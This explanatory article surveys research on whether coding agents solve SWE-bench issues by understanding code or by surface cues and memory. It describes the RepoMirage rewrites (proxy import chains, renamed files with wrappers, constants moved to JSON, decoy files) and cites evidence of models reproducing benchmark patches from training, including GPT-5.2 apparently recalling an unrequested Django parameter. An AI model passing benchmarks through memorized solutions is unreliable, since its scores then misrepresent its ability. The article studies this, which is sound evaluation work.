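# Rewriting Code Repositories to Test Whether Coding Agents Rely on File Names, Imports and Other Surface Cues

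## What must a coding agent do in a repository, and what counts as a surface cue?

A coding agent is a language model with software tools that let it work on a program without a person directing each step. The agent starts from a repository, which is the folder holding a project's source files, tests and documentation, and an issue, which is a written bug report or request. It returns a patch, a set of edits meant to resolve the issue. Large projects have thousands of files and a typical fix changes one or two of them, so the agent's success depends heavily on finding the right files. It can find them by working out what the program does or by matching words in the issue to the names of files and functions, and a correct patch looks the same either way. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried to distinguish these methods by rewriting repositories. They changed names, import lines and layout without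 changing the program's behaviour, then measured whether the agent still succeeded.

### One issue, from report to patch

An agent works in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out through a tool such as a command line or file editor, and observes the result, which informs its next action (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*). The recorded sequence of actions and results is the agent's trajectory. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools and prompts and sets any limit on steps or cost.

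*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) prints several full trajectories from GPT-4 Turbo, a model long since surpassed, but whose steps are easy to follow. One trajectory deals with an issue in Requests, a Python library for sending web requests. A user had reported that `requests/sessions.py` contains the line `method = builtin_str(method)`, which turns the byte string `b'GET'` into the text `"b'GET'"`, including the prefix and quotation marks. The server does not recognise this as a method and returns a "not found" error.

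The agent searched for a file named `sessions.py` and found two matches, one under `build/lib/requests` and one under `requests`. It assumed the copy under `build` was a by-product of packaging and opened the other. That file has 671 lines, and the viewer shows at most 100 at a time, so the agent searched the file for `builtin_str`. It found the name on line 16, in an import, and on line 428, in the statement the user had quoted. It inserted a check above line 428 that decodes a byte string into ordinary text. It then wrote a short script that sends a request with the method `b'GET'`, ran it, received a success code, deleted the script and submitted the patch, which passed the tests. The project's own fix, known as the gold patch, changed the same statement, using a helper function that Requests already had.

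The prompt had advised the agent to reproduce the bug first, but the agent ran its script only after the edit. It had therefore found line 428 from the words of the issue rather than by running code.

A trajectory for Pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes, is less clear-cut. The user complained that the `--notes` option, which sets the comment tags Pylint should report, ignored tags made only of punctuation, such as `???`. The issue named no file in Pylint's own code. Here the agent did run the program first to reproduce the bug, but it then chose a file by counting matching words. It searched the repository for "notes", found 24 matches in 11 files, and opened `pylint/checkers/misc.py` because nine of the matches were there.

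### How SWE-bench scores a patch

Both issues come from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark that most later work on coding agents builds on. Its creators collected about 90,000 pull requests (code changes that contributors propose to a project) from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each code change and kept only the candidates in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the codebase has 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests, and the gold patch edits 1.7 files and about 33 lines. The files that the gold patch changes are called the target files.

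The agent sees the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests used to evaluate its patch. After the agent submits a patch, the benchmark applies it and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and must pass once the issue is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the original code and must still pass, to show that the patch hasn't broken something else. The patch resolves the issue only if both groups pass. An agent's resolve rate is the share of issues it resolves.

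Some of the original tasks were close to impossible because the issue was vague or the tests checked for details that no one could know from the issue. To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the originals, with three developers labeling each, and filtered out 68.3% based on the labels (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks, which tend to be small jobs in well-known projects. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that 87% are bug fixes, nearly half come from the web framework Django, and an experienced engineer could finish around 90% in under an hour each.

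The subset is no longer a good measure of the best models. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the subset. Its reviewers had found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, and signs that the leading models had been trained on some of the solutions. Flawed tests matter less in an experiment that compares one agent's results on two versions of a repository than in a ranking, because a test that wrongly rejects good patches will tend to reject them in both versions. Memorization is a bigger problem for such an experiment because it gives the agent another way to find the right file.

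### Localisation and repair

To resolve an issue, a coding agent must find the files and functions that need to change (localisation) and then write a change that works (repair). Very roughly, its chance of success is the chance that it finds the right place multiplied by the chance that it then writes a correct fix.

Jimenez and colleagues could separate finding the code to change from repairing it because their first experiments used no agent. They put selected files in the model's prompt and asked for a patch. In one setting they selected the files with BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, here the text of the issue. In the "oracle" setting they supplied the target files. Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of issues with BM25 and 4.8% with the oracle. It resolved 5.9% when they also hid everything in those files except the edited lines and a margin of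 15 lines around them. Showing the model where to edit more than doubled its success rate, but it still failed on more than nine issues in ten, so repair was much the larger obstacle in 2023. Scores have since risen, with the best result on the Verified subset reaching 80.9% by February 2026, but the method of separating the two skills is still valid.

In the same experiment, with room for 27,000 tokens of code (a token is a word or a piece of one), BM25 retrieved every target file in about 40% of the tasks and none of them in almost half. Since BM25 matches words without analyzing what the code does, shared vocabulary is enough to find the right files for a large minority of SWE-bench issues. An agent that can search again with better words should do better than a single query.

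We cannot tell from a resolve rate whether that is what happened, because runs with the same outcome can involve very different behaviour, as Ayyad and colleagues point out. The trajectories help, but they don't always settle the question. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *REPOMIRAGE* that GPT-5 opened exactly one file in 53.8% of the Verified tasks it solved. The agent may have needed only one file because it understood the report very well, or it may have opened the file that the report named.

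### What counts as a surface cue

A surface cue is a feature of a repository that points to relevant code without the agent working out what the code does. The Requests and Pylint cases supply an example of each of the main kinds:

- A file name. The issue mentions `sessions.py`, and a file of that name exists.
- A path. One copy of `sessions.py` sits under `build/lib`, which suggests that it is not the copy to edit.
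- An import line. Line 16 of `sessions.py` imports `builtin_str` from a module named `compat`, so a reader can guess where the function comes from without opening another file.
- An identifier, meaning the name of a function, class or variable. Searching for `builtin_str` led straight to the faulty statement.
- A nearby constant. In Pylint's `misc.py` the default tags `FIXME`, `XXX` and `TODO` stand some twenty lines above the code that uses them, which makes the purpose of that code fairly plain.

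Using such cues is legitimate. Developers choose names to help other people find things, and a maintainer who received the Requests report would open `sessions.py` too. But the link between a name and a behaviour is a convention. Python will run the same code from a file named `blue_kettle.py` if every import is updated to match.

An agent can instead use evidence that depends on what the program does. It can follow the calls from one function to the next, checking at each step which code receives the data, or it can run the program and observe the result. One of the issues that OpenAI printed, from the algebra library SymPy, gives a few lines of code that crash inside a function called `kernS`. Running those lines produces a traceback, Python's list of the files and line numbers active at the moment of the crash, which leads to the faulty function. The issue also includes the line `from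 sympy.core.sympify import kernS`, which gives the location of the same file. An agent that runs the example and an agent that converts the import into a path will both find that file.

Whether text such as an import line serves as a surface cue depends on how the agent uses it. An agent that reads `from .compat import builtin_str` and concludes that the function's code is in `compat` is relying on a cue, and it will be wrong if `compat` only re-exports a function defined elsewhere. To trace the program instead, the agent has to open `compat` and follow the name to its definition.

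### Changing the presentation while keeping the behaviour

An experimenter can find out which kind of evidence an agent needs by disrupting the cues. A semantics-preserving perturbation changes a repository's text or layout without changing the program's observable behaviour, so the same inputs still give the same outputs and errors. Each rewritten copy is called a variant. A simple example is renaming a file and correcting every import that mentions it. Li and colleagues altered imports, file names and the position of constants.

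Let s(R) be the share of issues that an agent resolves in the original repositories and s(R′) the share it resolves in the variants, with the issues, tests, model and scaffold held fixed. The programs behave identically, so an agent that relied only on their behaviour would have no reason to do better on one set than on the other. If s(R) − s(R′) is clearly above zero, the presentation of the code affected the agent's success. The difference alone doesn't establish why, since the agent may have lost a cue or the variant may just be longer or harder to read.

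### Earlier tests on single pieces of code

Comparing an agent's performance on original and rewritten repositories follows the logic of metamorphic testing, which software engineers use when they don't know what a program's correct output should be but do know how two outputs should be related. For example, they can check that a calculator gives the same answer for sin(x) and sin(π − x) without knowing the true value. Here the expected relation is that the agent succeeds equally often on both versions of a repository. Research on language models added the concern that models may rely on shortcuts. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gave models pairs of sentences that share most of their words although one does not follow from the other, and models with good scores on the usual test often judged that it did. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon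 and Yahav, 2020) changed the predictions of code models by renaming variables or adding unused ones. *ReCode* (2023) extended the approach to models that write code, with rewrites of names, comments and formatting.

In *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability of Large Language Models*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task close to what an agent does. They planted a one-line fault in each of 1,307 Python and Java programs and asked ten models for the number of the faulty line. Whenever a model answered correctly, they made changes that didn't affect what the program did and asked again. In 78% of cases, the model then missed the fault. Models found it again 29% of the time with misleading variable names, 26% with misleading comments, and 20% with dead code (statements that never affect the result). In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified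 a loop that stopped one row too early in a chess-puzzle program. After the researchers renamed a function and a variable and added a false comment, it chose a correct line further down instead.

The 78% probably overstates the effect of the edits. The experiment keeps only the cases a model got right once, and a model that was partly guessing would get some of those wrong on a second attempt even without an edit. Several of the edits also add false information to the program, so they measure how easily a model is misled as well as how much it depended on the original names.

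The figure also doesn't carry over to agents. A model in these experiments receives the whole program in its prompt and answers from reading alone. It never searches, so file names, paths and imports between files hardly matter. An agent has to search, but it can also run the code. Haroon and colleagues note that older fault-finding methods withstand such edits because they work from test runs and records of which lines were executed. If a file is renamed, the traceback prints the new name. An agent that makes good use of this information might need a few more steps after a rewrite but otherwise perform just as well.

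But those steps are limited, and searching can use them up. Yang and colleagues tried different search tools with GPT-4 Turbo on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. The agent resolved 18.0% of issues with a tool that lists all matching files at once, 15.7% with no special search tool, and 12.0% with a tool that shows matches one by one. The last result was lowest because the agent tended to page through every match until it ran out of budget or context window. A rewrite that adds plausible matches could similarly reduce the number of issues resolved by an agent that is able to understand the code. The size of any loss therefore depends on both the model and its scaffold, which is why Li and colleagues ran all eight of their models in mini-SWE-agent, a bare loop that gives the model a command line and no other tools.

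## How much can an agent infer from the issue text and from memory?

Before changing any repository, Li and colleagues ran their agents on the original ones and counted the files each agent opened. A file counted as opened if a command showed the agent any of its contents, so a search that printed one matching line counted but a directory listing did not. Among the Verified issues it resolved, GPT-5 opened exactly one file in just over half, at most three in 88.0%, and 2.15 on average. DeepSeek-V3.2 opened at most three files in 55.7% of the issues it resolved and averaged 3.97.

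More than 80% of Verified issues need edits to only one file, so an agent that goes straight to the right file, by whatever method, has little reason to open a second. Opening so few files in a large codebase is therefore not necessarily a sign of shortcuts. The number of files opened also doesn't track resolve rate across models. GPT-4.1 opened the fewest files per issue (1.69) and had the lowest resolve rate (38.4%), but MiniMax-M2.7 opened only slightly more (2.24) and had the highest (78.2%). Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 17.32 and resolved 70.6%.

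### The names in the issue text

Issues often reveal where the code needs to change. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) found that 27% of SWE-bench Verified issues contain path information for a target file. In *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, the 300-task subset, mention a file, class or function name that identifies the right place.

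Xu and colleagues call this the keyword shortcut. To test localisation tools without it, they built KA-LogicQuery (KA means "keyword-agnostic"), a set of questions that describe code only by its structure. A typical question asks for every function that has more than 15 parameters and is not an `__init__` method, which sets up a new object. In the astronomy library Astropy, the answer is two functions in different files, `convolve_fft` with 19 parameters and `_verify_keywords` with 17. The benchmark applies 25 questions to each of nine repositories, for 225 queries in total. Several models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, proposed locations for the answer key, and two of the researchers checked each one.

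Xu and colleagues tested four existing tools on the structural queries, and all four did badly. The best was LocAgent, an agent that searches a graph of the codebase, here running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It found every correct file for 22.22% of the queries and at least one for 54.67%. On the ordinary issues of SWE-bench Lite, its first choice of file was right 77.74% of the time. The gap was larger for SweRank, which ranks code by its similarity to the query. Its larger version had the best first-choice score of any tool on the issues, 83.21%, but found every correct file for only 4.44% of the structural queries. Xu and colleagues' own tool, LogicLoc, uses a language model to translate the question into a formal query over facts extracted from the code. It found every correct file for 68.44% of the structural queries.

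SweRank's results are good evidence that a tool can do well on SWE-bench issues by comparing text. The size of the drop is weaker evidence about coding agents, because the structural queries differ from bug reports in more than vocabulary. Answering one means finding every place that fits a pattern, whereas a Lite issue has 1.15 correct locations on average. The queries also suit a different method, since an agent with a command line could probably answer the question about parameters with a few lines of Python. The tools also ran on models from 2024. The researchers trusted newer agents to help draw up the answer key, which suggests that those agents find such questions much easier.

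A closer test of wording is to rephrase the same bug report. *CRCA-Context* does this for all 300 Lite issues, using fixed rules that compress the text, turn it into bullet points, rewrite it in the style of a user's message, or add irrelevant instructions or context. It then checks whether simple search formulas still rank the target files in their top five. The score, F1@5, combines the share of those five files that are correct with the share of correct files that appear among them, and it cannot exceed 0.33 when only one file is correct. BM25's score fell from 0.203 on the original issues to 0.187 on the worst version, and the score of TF-IDF, another formula based on word counts, fell from 0.210 to 0.190.

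These are losses of 8% and 10%, but taking the worst of several versions would produce some loss even if rephrasing made no difference on average. The rewrites mostly change an issue's length and format, so they probably keep its file and function names, and therefore most of what the formulas match on.

Agents may respond more strongly to a new issue description. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), GPT-5.2 resolved 57.0% of SWE-bench issues when given the original descriptions and 70.8% when given descriptions written by a language model. Qwen3-30B's rate rose from 30.3% to 46.9%. A new description can also add information, so wording alone may not explain these gains.

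### Naming the file without seeing the repository

An agent may also know the project already, since SWE-bench draws on popular public code that models see in training. Liang and colleagues tested for this by giving ten OpenAI and Anthropic models only the project's name and the issue text, then asking for the path of the file to change. An answer counted only if it exactly matched a path in the gold patch. The repositories in SWE-bench Verified have 764 Python files on average, so a blind guess would almost never succeed. The models were right 60% to 76% of the time, and o3, released in April 2025, scored highest.

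Some of this is inference from the issue. A report about scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, describes a problem with the class `RidgeClassifierCV` and includes the line `from sklearn import linear_model`, which strongly hints at the folder. But when the researchers left out issues that contain a path or an import line, o3 still scored 70%.

To estimate how much of the accuracy came from memory, the researchers repeated the test on issues whose solutions the models were less likely to have seen. One set had 217 issues from the SWE-bench projects, most of them newer than the benchmark. Another had 245 issues from seven other popular Python projects, including pandas, NumPy and PyTorch. The paper's abstract reports accuracy of at most 53% on the other projects, but its chart shows o3 at 55% and Claude Opus 4 at 56%. Across the ten models, the chart's figures average 67% on Verified and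 50% on each of the other two sets.

On these figures, the models did no better on newer issues from the SWE-bench projects than on issues from elsewhere. This suggests that they remember particular issues and fixes. It gives less support to the researchers' second explanation, that models are generally more familiar with the twelve SWE-bench projects. However, the paper's text gives a range of 50% to 68% for the newer issues, while its chart shows 43% to 59%. If the higher range is correct, general familiarity would matter more.

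Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, with a useful addition. In a second condition the model also received a list of the repository's file paths, though still no code. For comparison they used two batches from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new issues, and 500 issues from BeetleBox, a collection of bugs, in five projects such as Ansible and LangChain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored as follows:

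| Issues | Issue only: all target files | Issue only: at least one | With file paths: all target files | With file paths: at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500) | 65% | 73% | 76% | 84% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 (109) | 17% | 35% | 43% | 87% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 (50) | 12% | 34% | 28% | 74% |
| BeetleBox (500) | 12% | 43% | 21% | 69% |

The first column of scores, which the researchers emphasize, overstates the role of memory. There, the result for naming all the target files is more than five times as high on Verified as on BeetleBox. The second column, for naming at least one target file, can differ from the first only if some fixes change several files. On BeetleBox the two differ by 31 points, so at least 31% of its fixes change several files, and any model would find those harder to list in full. Finding at least one target file is a fairer comparison.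 Verified still leads on that measure, with 73% against 34% to 43%, so memory probably still plays some role.

The last column is the most relevant to surface cues. On the January 2025 issues, adding the list of paths raised the share of issues for which the model named at least one correct file from 35% to 87%, slightly above the score on Verified. The researchers say the model's training data ended in November 2024, so it is unlikely to have seen those fixes. The model could name more than one file, which makes the task easier, but it still found a relevant file in most cases using only the issue and the file names, without reading any code.

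### Recalling the fix

Models can reproduce the repair from memory, as well as its location. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues gave eight models the lines just before the changed code in each Verified task and asked them to continue. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of tasks, the highest share, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%, the lowest. Some of these matches are probably coincidence, because a changed passage may be a single obvious line. The researchers also deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked the models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. On Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences that Claude Opus 4 wrote also appeared in the real fix, compared with 18.2% on the newer issues from the same projects.

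Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, for memory of individual Verified issues. Human experts divided each issue into pieces of information, ordered from broad to specific. The model first saw the task's ID and a few of the broad pieces, and had no access to the repository. After each round, the experts checked its answer against the hidden solution for details the prompt had not yet revealed, then decided whether to show another piece or ask for a more concrete answer. They graded the results at four levels: no recall, recall of the affected files or symbols, recall of the logic of the repair, and recall of the patch or tests themselves. For every model, more than 65% of issues showed clear evidence of leakage, and more than 18% reached the highest level.

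The 65% is hard to interpret because it depends so much on the experts, who divided the issue, judged the answers and chose when to stop. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed, and it has no comparison set of issues that the models could not have seen. Such a set would matter most for the recall of files and symbols, since the models that Liang and colleagues tested could name the right file for about half of the issues outside the benchmark. The 18% is stronger evidence because the lines of a patch are much harder to guess, although a model given most of a detailed bug report may work out a short fix.

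OpenAI ran an automated version of this test before it gave up on Verified. It gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to draw details out of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. One judge model rated how much new information each reply contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away in the strongest cases. All three models reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Asked about an Astropy task, Claude Opus 4.5 named the file `astropy/table/table.py` and the method the fix had changed, and quoted a two-line comment from it word for word. OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks on which this happened.

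A model that can recall a patch when asked may not use that memory when it works as an agent. OpenAI's best evidence that it sometimes does is a Django task whose tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue does not explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", which are later versions of Django. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible.

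Switching to another benchmark has not easily solved the problem. OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same probe found fewer and milder cases and no complete patch reproduced word for word. OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because it estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

### Why researchers turned to changing the repository

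With newer issues, a model is less likely to be relying on memory, but the file names are still in place, and the January 2025 scores suggest that a model can make considerable progress using those names. Newer issues also involve different bugs and often different projects, so a lower score may only mean that the tasks are harder. Li and colleagues make the same objection to building new benchmarks that require more files, because a new environment and a new kind of task make it difficult to tell what caused a failure.

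They therefore kept the issues, bugs and tests but changed the repositories, as Chen and colleagues later did by renaming paths and symbols throughout. Suppose a login bug is in Django's `django/contrib/auth/backends.py` and the experimenter gives that file an unrelated name. An agent that goes to the path it remembers will not find the code, and neither will one that searches for `backends.py` because the issue mentions an authentication backend. A traceback would still lead to the file. Renaming the file disrupts both memory and word matching, so a fall in the resolve rate could come from the loss of either one.

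## How are imports, file names and constants rewritten without changing the program?

Renaming a file such as `backends.py` breaks every import that uses the old name, and correcting those imports would point the agent to the renamed file. RepoMirage, Li and colleagues' set of rewritten SWE-bench Verified tasks, instead leaves the imports unchanged and puts a small loader where the file used to be. It combines this with two other rewrites, which reroute some of the renamed file's own imports and move its constants into data files.

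All three rewrites change files on disk, mostly in and around the target files. Chen and colleagues instead leave paths and symbols on disk unchanged and translate them only in what the agent sees. RepoMirage leaves the issue text unchanged, although an earlier version by Li and colleagues, with 158 tasks, altered the prompts too.

### An example package

The rewrites are easiest to follow on a small invented package called Parcel, which works out delivery charges for an online shop:

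```
parcel/
    __init__.py
    checkout.py
    rates.py
    zones.py
```

The file `checkout.py` contains the line `from parcel.rates import postage`, and `rates.py` looks like this:

```python
import math
import re

from .zones import surcharge

BASE_FEE = 4.5
PER_KILO = 0.8
MAX_KILOS = 30

def postage(total, weight, country):
    kilos = math.ceil(float(re.match(r"[\d.]+", weight).group()))
    if kilos > MAX_KILOS:
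        raise ValueError("parcel over 30 kg")
    if total > 60:
        return surcharge(country)
    return BASE_FEE + PER_KILO * kilos + surcharge(country)
```

Suppose a shop owner reports that `parcel.rates` charges the full postage on an order of exactly 60 euros, although orders of 60 euros or more should incur only the surcharge for the customer's country. The gold patch changes `total > 60` to `total >= 60`, so `rates.py` is the target file. An agent can find this file from the module name in the issue, or search for "postage" to find the function and "60" to find the faulty line.

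The rewritten code below shows one way to carry out the steps Li and colleagues describe. The prefixes `proxy_` and `dependency_` come from RepoMirage, but the other names are made up.

### Rerouting an import

The line `import re` gives Parcel access to Python's module for matching text patterns. The first rewrite replaces this line with an import from a small proxy file, which imports from another proxy file, and so on through four layers. Only the last file imports the real module:

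```python
# parcel/rates.py
from proxy_a41 import dep_q8 as _vx

# proxy_a41.py
from proxy_c07 import dep_t2 as dep_q8

# proxy_c07.py
from proxy_h92 import dep_z5 as dep_t2

# proxy_h92.py
from proxy_n35 import dep_b1 as dep_z5

# proxy_n35.py
import re as dep_b1
```

These four files form a proxy chain. The word after `as` is a local label for whatever the line imports, so each file can give the module a new label. In `rates.py` the label is `_vx`, and the call `re.match` becomes `_vx.match`. The `math` module has its own chain and the label `_ku`.

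The program behaves as before because all these labels refer to the same object. Python's *The import system* explains that Python caches each module it imports and returns the cached module whenever a program imports the same name again. The module at the end of the chain is therefore the one any other file would get from `import re`.

The rewrite removes the library's name from the import line but keeps the way the code uses the library. Anyone who knows `re` can guess what `_vx.match(r"[\d.]+", weight)` does, so Li and colleagues overstate the effect when they say that an agent must now trace the path across several files to understand an imported component. An agent that isn't sure can also print `_vx` in Python to see the module's name without opening any proxy files. In Parcel, the agent doesn't need to identify the module, because the faulty comparison has nothing to do with pattern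 matching.

### Which imports go through a chain

Li and colleagues build chains only for absolute imports whose targets don't depend on the repository's own layout. Their examples are `json` and `re`.

An absolute import gives a module's full name. A relative import starts with a dot, and Python resolves it from the package that contains the importing file. In `parcel/rates.py`, `from .zones import surcharge` imports `surcharge` from the `zones` module in `parcel`. If the experimenter copied that line into `proxy_n35.py`, at the top of the repository, Python would raise an error because that file belongs to no package. Leaving relative imports out avoids such errors.

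An import that gives the full name still does not qualify if it points to one of the project's own files. For example, `from parcel.zones import surcharge` is an absolute import, but it would stay as it is.

The rule would leave most of the imports unchanged in the forms file of Django 5.0, a later version than the benchmark uses. Of the file's ten import lines, only `import copy` and `import datetime`, which load modules from Python's standard library, would qualify for rewriting. The other eight would stay unchanged. Seven of them import from other parts of Django by their full names, such as `from django.forms.fields import Field`, and one is a relative import from `.renderers`.

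The proxy chains therefore hide the target file's links to outside libraries but leave the links between the project's own files visible. An agent tracing a bug from one project file to another mostly needs those links. In Parcel, `checkout.py` still shows that `postage` comes from `parcel.rates`, and the target file still shows that `surcharge` comes from `.zones`.

This is much narrower than the purpose Li and colleagues give for the rewrite. They argue that import statements "often expose cross-file relations directly" and so help agents find relevant files. That is true of `from .zones import surcharge`, which the rewrite leaves unchanged, but hardly true of `import re`, because almost no issue in a project requires a change to Python's own pattern-matching module. The restriction also affects what we can infer from a fall in the resolve rate about how agents follow a program's structure.

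### Replacing a file with a folder of the same name

The second rewrite gives the target file an uninformative name. In Parcel, `rates.py` becomes `amber_quill_t7.py`, and a wrapper package, a new folder called `rates`, takes its place. The folder contains one file, `__init__.py`, which loads the renamed file when the program runs.

The old import path still works because a module name in Python can refer to a file or a folder. To import `parcel.rates`, Python first imports `parcel` and then looks inside it for `rates`. Where it used to find `rates.py`, it now finds a `rates` folder containing `__init__.py`, treats the folder as a package and runs that file. `checkout.py` and the tests don't need to change.

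The wrapper for Parcel could look like this:

```python
# parcel/rates/__init__.py
import sys
from importlib import util
from pathlib import Path

target = Path(__file__).resolve().parent.parent / "amber_quill_t7.py"
plan = util.spec_from_file_location(__name__, target)
real = util.module_from_spec(plan)    # still empty
sys.modules[__name__] = real          # cached under the old name
plan.loader.exec_module(real)         # runs the renamed file
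```

The first line after the imports builds the path of the renamed file, which is one folder up. The next line pairs that path with the old name, `parcel.rates`, which Python has stored in `__name__`. The wrapper then creates an empty module, puts it in the cache under the old name, and runs the renamed file's code inside it. When the import finishes, Python returns whatever the cache holds under that name, so `checkout.py` gets the module that contains the real `postage` function. This sequence follows a recipe in Python's documentation for importing a source file from its path.

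The relative import in the target file also still works because the module keeps its old name. Python treats the code as `parcel.rates`, so `.zones` still resolves to `parcel.zones`.

A one-line wrapper, `from ..amber_quill_t7 import *`, could break the program. According to Real Python's *wildcard import*, the star imports only the names in the module's `__all__` list or, if there is no list, the names that don't start with an underscore. In Django 5.0, the forms file's `__all__` lists only `BaseForm` and `Form`, so the star would skip `DeclarativeFieldsMetaclass`, another class defined in that file. Any code that imported this class from the old path would crash.

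The one-line version can also interfere with tests. Tests often replace a function with a fake one, for instance by assigning a fake `surcharge` to `parcel.rates`. With a star import, this would replace only the wrapper's copy of the name, and `postage` would still call the real function. Loading the whole file under its old module name avoids both problems.

This rewrite removes the match between the file name and the issue, as well as the file path that a model may remember. But several other cues survive:

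- The folder still has the name `rates`, and its only file contains the new file name in plain text. An agent that opens the wrapper is one step from the target.
- The function is still called `postage`, so a search for that word finds it in `amber_quill_t7.py`.
- A traceback still leads to the file.

Li and colleagues kept the old name in the folder, partly so that agents could still solve issues traceable only through that name.

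### Moving constants to data files

The third rewrite takes constant values out of the target file and stores them in JSON, a plain-text format for data. Each JSON file holds at most three values, so Parcel's four numbers need two files:

```
dependency_f3.json    {"k_19": 4.5, "k_52": 0.8, "k_07": 30}
dependency_u8.json    {"k_88": 60}
```

The target file reads both files when it loads, merges them into one dictionary, and looks up each value by its key. With all three rewrites in place, the code that used to be `rates.py` looks like this:

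```python
# parcel/amber_quill_t7.py
import json
from pathlib import Path

from proxy_e16 import dep_w4 as _ku
from proxy_a41 import dep_q8 as _vx

from .zones import surcharge

_values = {}
for _name in ("dependency_f3.json", "dependency_u8.json"):
    _text = (Path(__file__).parent / _name).read_text()
    _values.update(json.loads(_text))

BASE_FEE = _values["k_19"]
PER_KILO = _values["k_52"]
MAX_KILOS = _values["k_07"]

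def postage(total, weight, country):
    kilos = _ku.ceil(float(_vx.match(r"[\d.]+", weight).group()))
    if kilos > MAX_KILOS:
        raise ValueError("parcel over 30 kg")
    if total > _values["k_88"]:
        return surcharge(country)
    return BASE_FEE + PER_KILO * kilos + surcharge(country)
```

The bug is still there, and the fix is still to change `>` to `>=`.

Numbers and text come back from JSON unchanged, but some other Python values do not. According to the documentation for Python's `json` module, a JSON array becomes a list, so a tuple, Python's fixed sequence type, would be saved as an array and come back as a list. A program that used the tuple as a dictionary key would then crash, because Python doesn't allow lists as keys. A rewrite has to leave such values in place or convert them back. The problem may rarely arise in RepoMirage, since the moved values that Li and colleagues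 give as examples, such as loop limits and index offsets, are numbers.

This removes more of a cue when the programmer wrote the constant as a bare number instead of naming it. The bare `60` in the comparison was helpful because the issue mentions 60 euros. A search for "60" now finds `dependency_u8.json`, and the agent has to search again for `k_88` to reach the code. Moving the value of `BASE_FEE` removes much less, because the name still shows what the value is for, and an agent seldom needs to know that the fee is 4.5 to understand the calculation.

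Moving constants can also change where the fix belongs. If the shop owner had instead complained that the weight limit should be 35 kg, fixing the original repository would have meant editing one number in `rates.py`. In the variant, the agent could change the number in `dependency_f3.json` or replace the lookup in the Python file. Either would work, but the JSON file did not exist when the project's developers wrote the gold patch.

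### Adding decoys

After a rename, a search for "postage" would still lead an agent to the right file. To make this harder, Li and colleagues place decoys near the target. These are files that closely resemble it but differ in a few details, and the program never imports or runs them. With two decoys, the finished Parcel repository looks like this:

```
proxy_a41.py, proxy_c07.py, proxy_h92.py, proxy_n35.py    chain for re
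proxy_e16.py and three more                               chain for math
parcel/
    __init__.py
    amber_quill_t7.py        the real code, formerly rates.py
    checkout.py
    cobalt_fern_x2.py        decoy
    dependency_f3.json
    dependency_u8.json
    dusty_lathe_k9.py        decoy
    rates/
        __init__.py          wrapper
    zones.py
```

A search for `def postage` now returns three files. The decoys differ from the target in small ways that would change what the program did if it used them. Li and colleagues give three examples, and a decoy for Parcel could include all of them:

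```python
# parcel/cobalt_fern_x2.py (extracts)
from proxy_e16 import dep_w4 as _vx    # labels swapped: _vx is now math
from proxy_a41 import dep_q8 as _ku    # and _ku is now re

MAX_KILOS = _values["k_52"]            # wrong key: the limit is now 0.8

def postage(total, weight, country):
    ...
    if kilos <= MAX_KILOS:             # condition reversed
        raise ValueError("parcel over 30 kg")
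```

An attentive reader can spot the reversed condition without leaving the file, because the code rejects light parcels with a message about heavy ones. The wrong key is harder to notice, since `_values["k_52"]` looks as plausible as `_values["k_07"]` until the reader opens the JSON file. Swapped labels are also harder to notice, because the reader has to work out from the chains or the calls which module each label refers to before seeing that the decoy tries to call `ceil` from `re`, which has no such function.

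An agent can find the real file without comparing the files line by line. It can open the wrapper to see which file it loads, or run `postage` and check in Python where the function comes from. If the agent does neither and edits a decoy, it may fail the tests even with the right fix, because they run the real file.

This rewrite removes a cue, but its decoys also test how easily an agent is misled, as do the misleading names and comments that Haroon and colleagues used.

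### A Django forms file

Li and colleagues show the rewrites at work on a real task, `django-14631`. The issue asks for a change to `BaseForm`, the class that contains most of Django's form logic, so that two of its members read their values through another class, `BoundField`. RepoMirage renamed the files that define the two classes:

| Original file | New name | Wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| `django/forms/forms.py` | `django/forms/flux_cinder_hh.py` | `django/forms/forms/__init__.py` |
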